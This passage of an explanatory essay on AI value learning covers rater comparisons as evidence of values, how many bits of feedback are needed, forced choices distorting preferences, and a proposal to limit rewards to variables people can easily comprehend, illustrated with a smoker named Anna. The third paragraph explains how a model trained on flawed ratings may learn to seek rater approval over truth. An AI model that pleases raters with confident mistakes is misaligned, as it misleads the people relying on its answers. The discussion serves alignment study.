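Developers of language models more often ask people directly. A rater compares two answers and picks one, and the developers train the model towards the answers that raters pick. These choices are also behaviour, so they are ambiguous in principle: a perverse rater could always pick the answer they think is worse. Developers assume that raters mostly pick the answer they think is better. This normative assumption covers only one simple type of action, so it is much easier to defend than one about everything Anna does.

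A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. If human values take 8,000 bits to specify and these comparisons are the AI's only source of information about them, it needs at least 8,000 comparisons. But if the AI has already learned about people from text and needs only 50 more bits to identify their values, 50 well-chosen comparisons might be enough in principle. Feedback can therefore work even if values are complex, as long as their conditional complexity, given what the AI already knows, is low.

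The comparisons have to include the cases that matter. Yudkowsky worries that labelled examples may leave some of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, and if values are fragile, 50 undetermined bytes could be disastrous. Simplicity can also favour the wrong target. Suppose raters sometimes approve of confident mistakes. "Give answers that raters approve of" fits those ratings, but "give true answers" needs extra bits to account for each approved mistake. With enough such mistakes, the rule about approval becomes the shorter description of the data.

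Forced choices can also distort what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people often have several competing utilities and can't compare some options, yet researchers usually make them choose. One possibility is that people then weigh the utilities against each other in their heads. Suppose a cigarette gives Anna 3 units of relief and costs her 2 units of health. If relief gets a weight of w and health gets 1 − w, she prefers to smoke when

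3w − 2(1 − w) > 0

which means w above 0.4. She might give relief a weight of 0.3 when she fills in a questionnaire at a clinic and 0.6 at a party. A learner that fits a single utility to both answers would treat one of them as an error, or settle on an average weight that she never uses.

### Limiting values to what people can comprehend

The preceding methods add information about planners, whereas *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a 2025 forum post, restricts the rewards. It claims that by default people care only about variables that they could easily understand or influence. If something was too hard for people to understand or affect in the past, it couldn't have become part of their values, and new values grow out of old ones. So the things people care about can't behave in arbitrarily complicated ways, even though the laws of physics may be arbitrarily complicated.

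The post proposes ease of comprehension as a new measure of simplicity. A variable is easier to comprehend if it changes slowly, smoothly and without sudden jumps, as the position of a ball usually does. People therefore care about diamonds and how they look, and much less about individual atoms inside a diamond or their quantum entanglement with other objects. An AI would first look for a model of the world that uses only the easiest variables, then add harder ones step by step to improve its predictions.

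For Anna, this would favour rewards about her breathing, money and lifespan over rewards about particular molecules in her lungs. It might also exclude the perfect planner's reward, which depends on her entire policy. That policy takes a million bits to describe, and she couldn't comprehend it. An ordinary simplicity prior doesn't exclude this reward, because once the policy is available, the reward takes only a few more bits to define.

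The proposal helps less with the reversed pair. Illness is about as easy to understand as health, and Anna can influence both, so the restriction applies equally to a reward and its opposite. An AI would still have to assume that she is usually trying to get what she wants.

People also have values they can't explain. Someone may love a song without knowing how their brain arrives at that judgement, and an accurate description of the judgement might be very long. A defender could reply that the song and the pleasure it gives are familiar, so the AI only has to leave people's ability to enjoy music intact. This reply is more convincing for an AI with a limited task than for one that has to compose songs people will love.

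The post's proposal is meant mainly for limited tasks. It would allow an AI to make cars pink with paint, but not by arranging individual water droplets in the air to create an illusion, because people find the droplets much harder to understand and control. Similarly, an AI helping Anna quit could remind her to use her patches but couldn't use subliminal effects on her mind. The author concedes that a precise definition won't be trivial to find, and the definition of what people can easily influence is still incomplete.
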